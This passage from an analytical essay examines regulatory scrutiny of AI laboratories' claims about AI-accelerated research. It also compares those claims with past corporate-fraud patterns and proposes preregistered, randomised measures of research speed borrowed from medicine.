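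The SEC is watching the AI industry's finances as well as its technology. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was monitoring AI companies' disclosures, as investors worried about circular deals, in which a company invests in a customer that then buys its products. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with computing power or chips, and all three bought shares in a private sale alongside its listing.

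The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating separately. On 30 September an official confirmed that it was looking into possible "unfair or deceptive acts" by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the demands covered safety incidents and some marketing materials. The FTC can find a claim deceptive without proving intent, much as California's motor vehicle department did with Tesla's product names. But it looks at claims that mislead consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because of how fast its maker does research. The FTC has announced no findings against either company.

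### Which patterns carry over

Some of the five patterns from the older cases apply to AI laboratories better than others. The table includes a sixth pattern, the nonexistent product, because it was central to the Nikola and Ovation cases.

| Pattern | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline that stays a year or two away | In part | OpenAI announced its research intern on schedule, but it wrote the definition and judged the result |
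| A proxy that replaces the goal | Yes | Laboratories count code, agent hours and tasks because they can't observe their research without AI |
| Results chosen after the fact | In part | Outsiders can rerun many public benchmarks but can't see which internal measures a laboratory left out |
| Human effort hidden behind claimed automation | In part | Customers can run a model without the laboratory's staff, but can't see how much those staff help it with research |
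| Secrecy that protects both inventions and failures | Yes | Research methods are valuable to rivals, and the same secrecy can hide a failure, a success or a danger |
| A product that does not exist | No, for released models | Millions of people use them |

The proxy pattern is the most worrying because it can occur without dishonesty. Watson's agreement with doctors was easy to count, and IBM came to promote it as evidence of quality. A laboratory could make the same mistake with code, especially if it also sells the tool that writes the code.

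Hidden human effort is less of a concern than it was at Nate. The laboratories have voluntarily published some unflattering figures, such as how often people step in during long tasks. But outsiders still can't tell how long an engineer spent preparing the instructions for a project that Claude is said to have led.

### What medicine could lend

A laboratory could register a measure of research speed before collecting the data, as drug companies do with a trial's primary outcome. For example, it might commit in January to take 200 research tasks, randomly choose which ones staff may use AI for, and report in April how long each group took. The registration would also specify who judges whether a task is finished and how to count tasks that staff abandon. OpenAI, which excluded uncertain outcomes from its published success rate, would then have to decide how to treat them before collecting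 the data.

A laboratory worried that the plan would reveal its research could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the plan's text. The string reveals nothing useful about the contents. When the laboratory later releases the text, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that nobody has changed it. An embedded evaluator could hold the plan in the meantime, so that the laboratory could not suppress it if the result was disappointing.

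Randomised tests would take up more working time as AI became more useful. If a laboratory withheld AI from 5% of its tasks, and those tasks took four times as long without it, total working time would rise by 15%. If they took 1.2 times as long, it would rise by only 1%. A laboratory that said the test took too much time would therefore be admitting that AI helps a great deal. It could reduce the extra time by using last year's model for those tasks instead of no AI, though the test would then measure only the gain since that model.

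Registering the share of AI-written code would not be enough, because registration does not make a poor proxy valid. But a laboratory could borrow from accelerated drug approval by publishing its code figures now, labelling them as an unproven proxy, and committing to a date for a randomised comparison. That comparison would have to finish within weeks, because AI tools change so quickly that METR's 2025 trial was a poor guide to those in use a year later.

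Someone would also have to enforce the rules. Medical journals could enforce registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, but AI laboratories announce their results on their own websites. The SEC has some leverage over listed companies. Since 2020 it has advised companies that report a business metric to explain how they calculate it and to disclose material changes in the method. Anthropic's undefined "contribution" to code would be a good metric to start with. Many clinical trials have missed their deadlines for posting results, which suggests that even a clear legal duty may not be enough without penalties.
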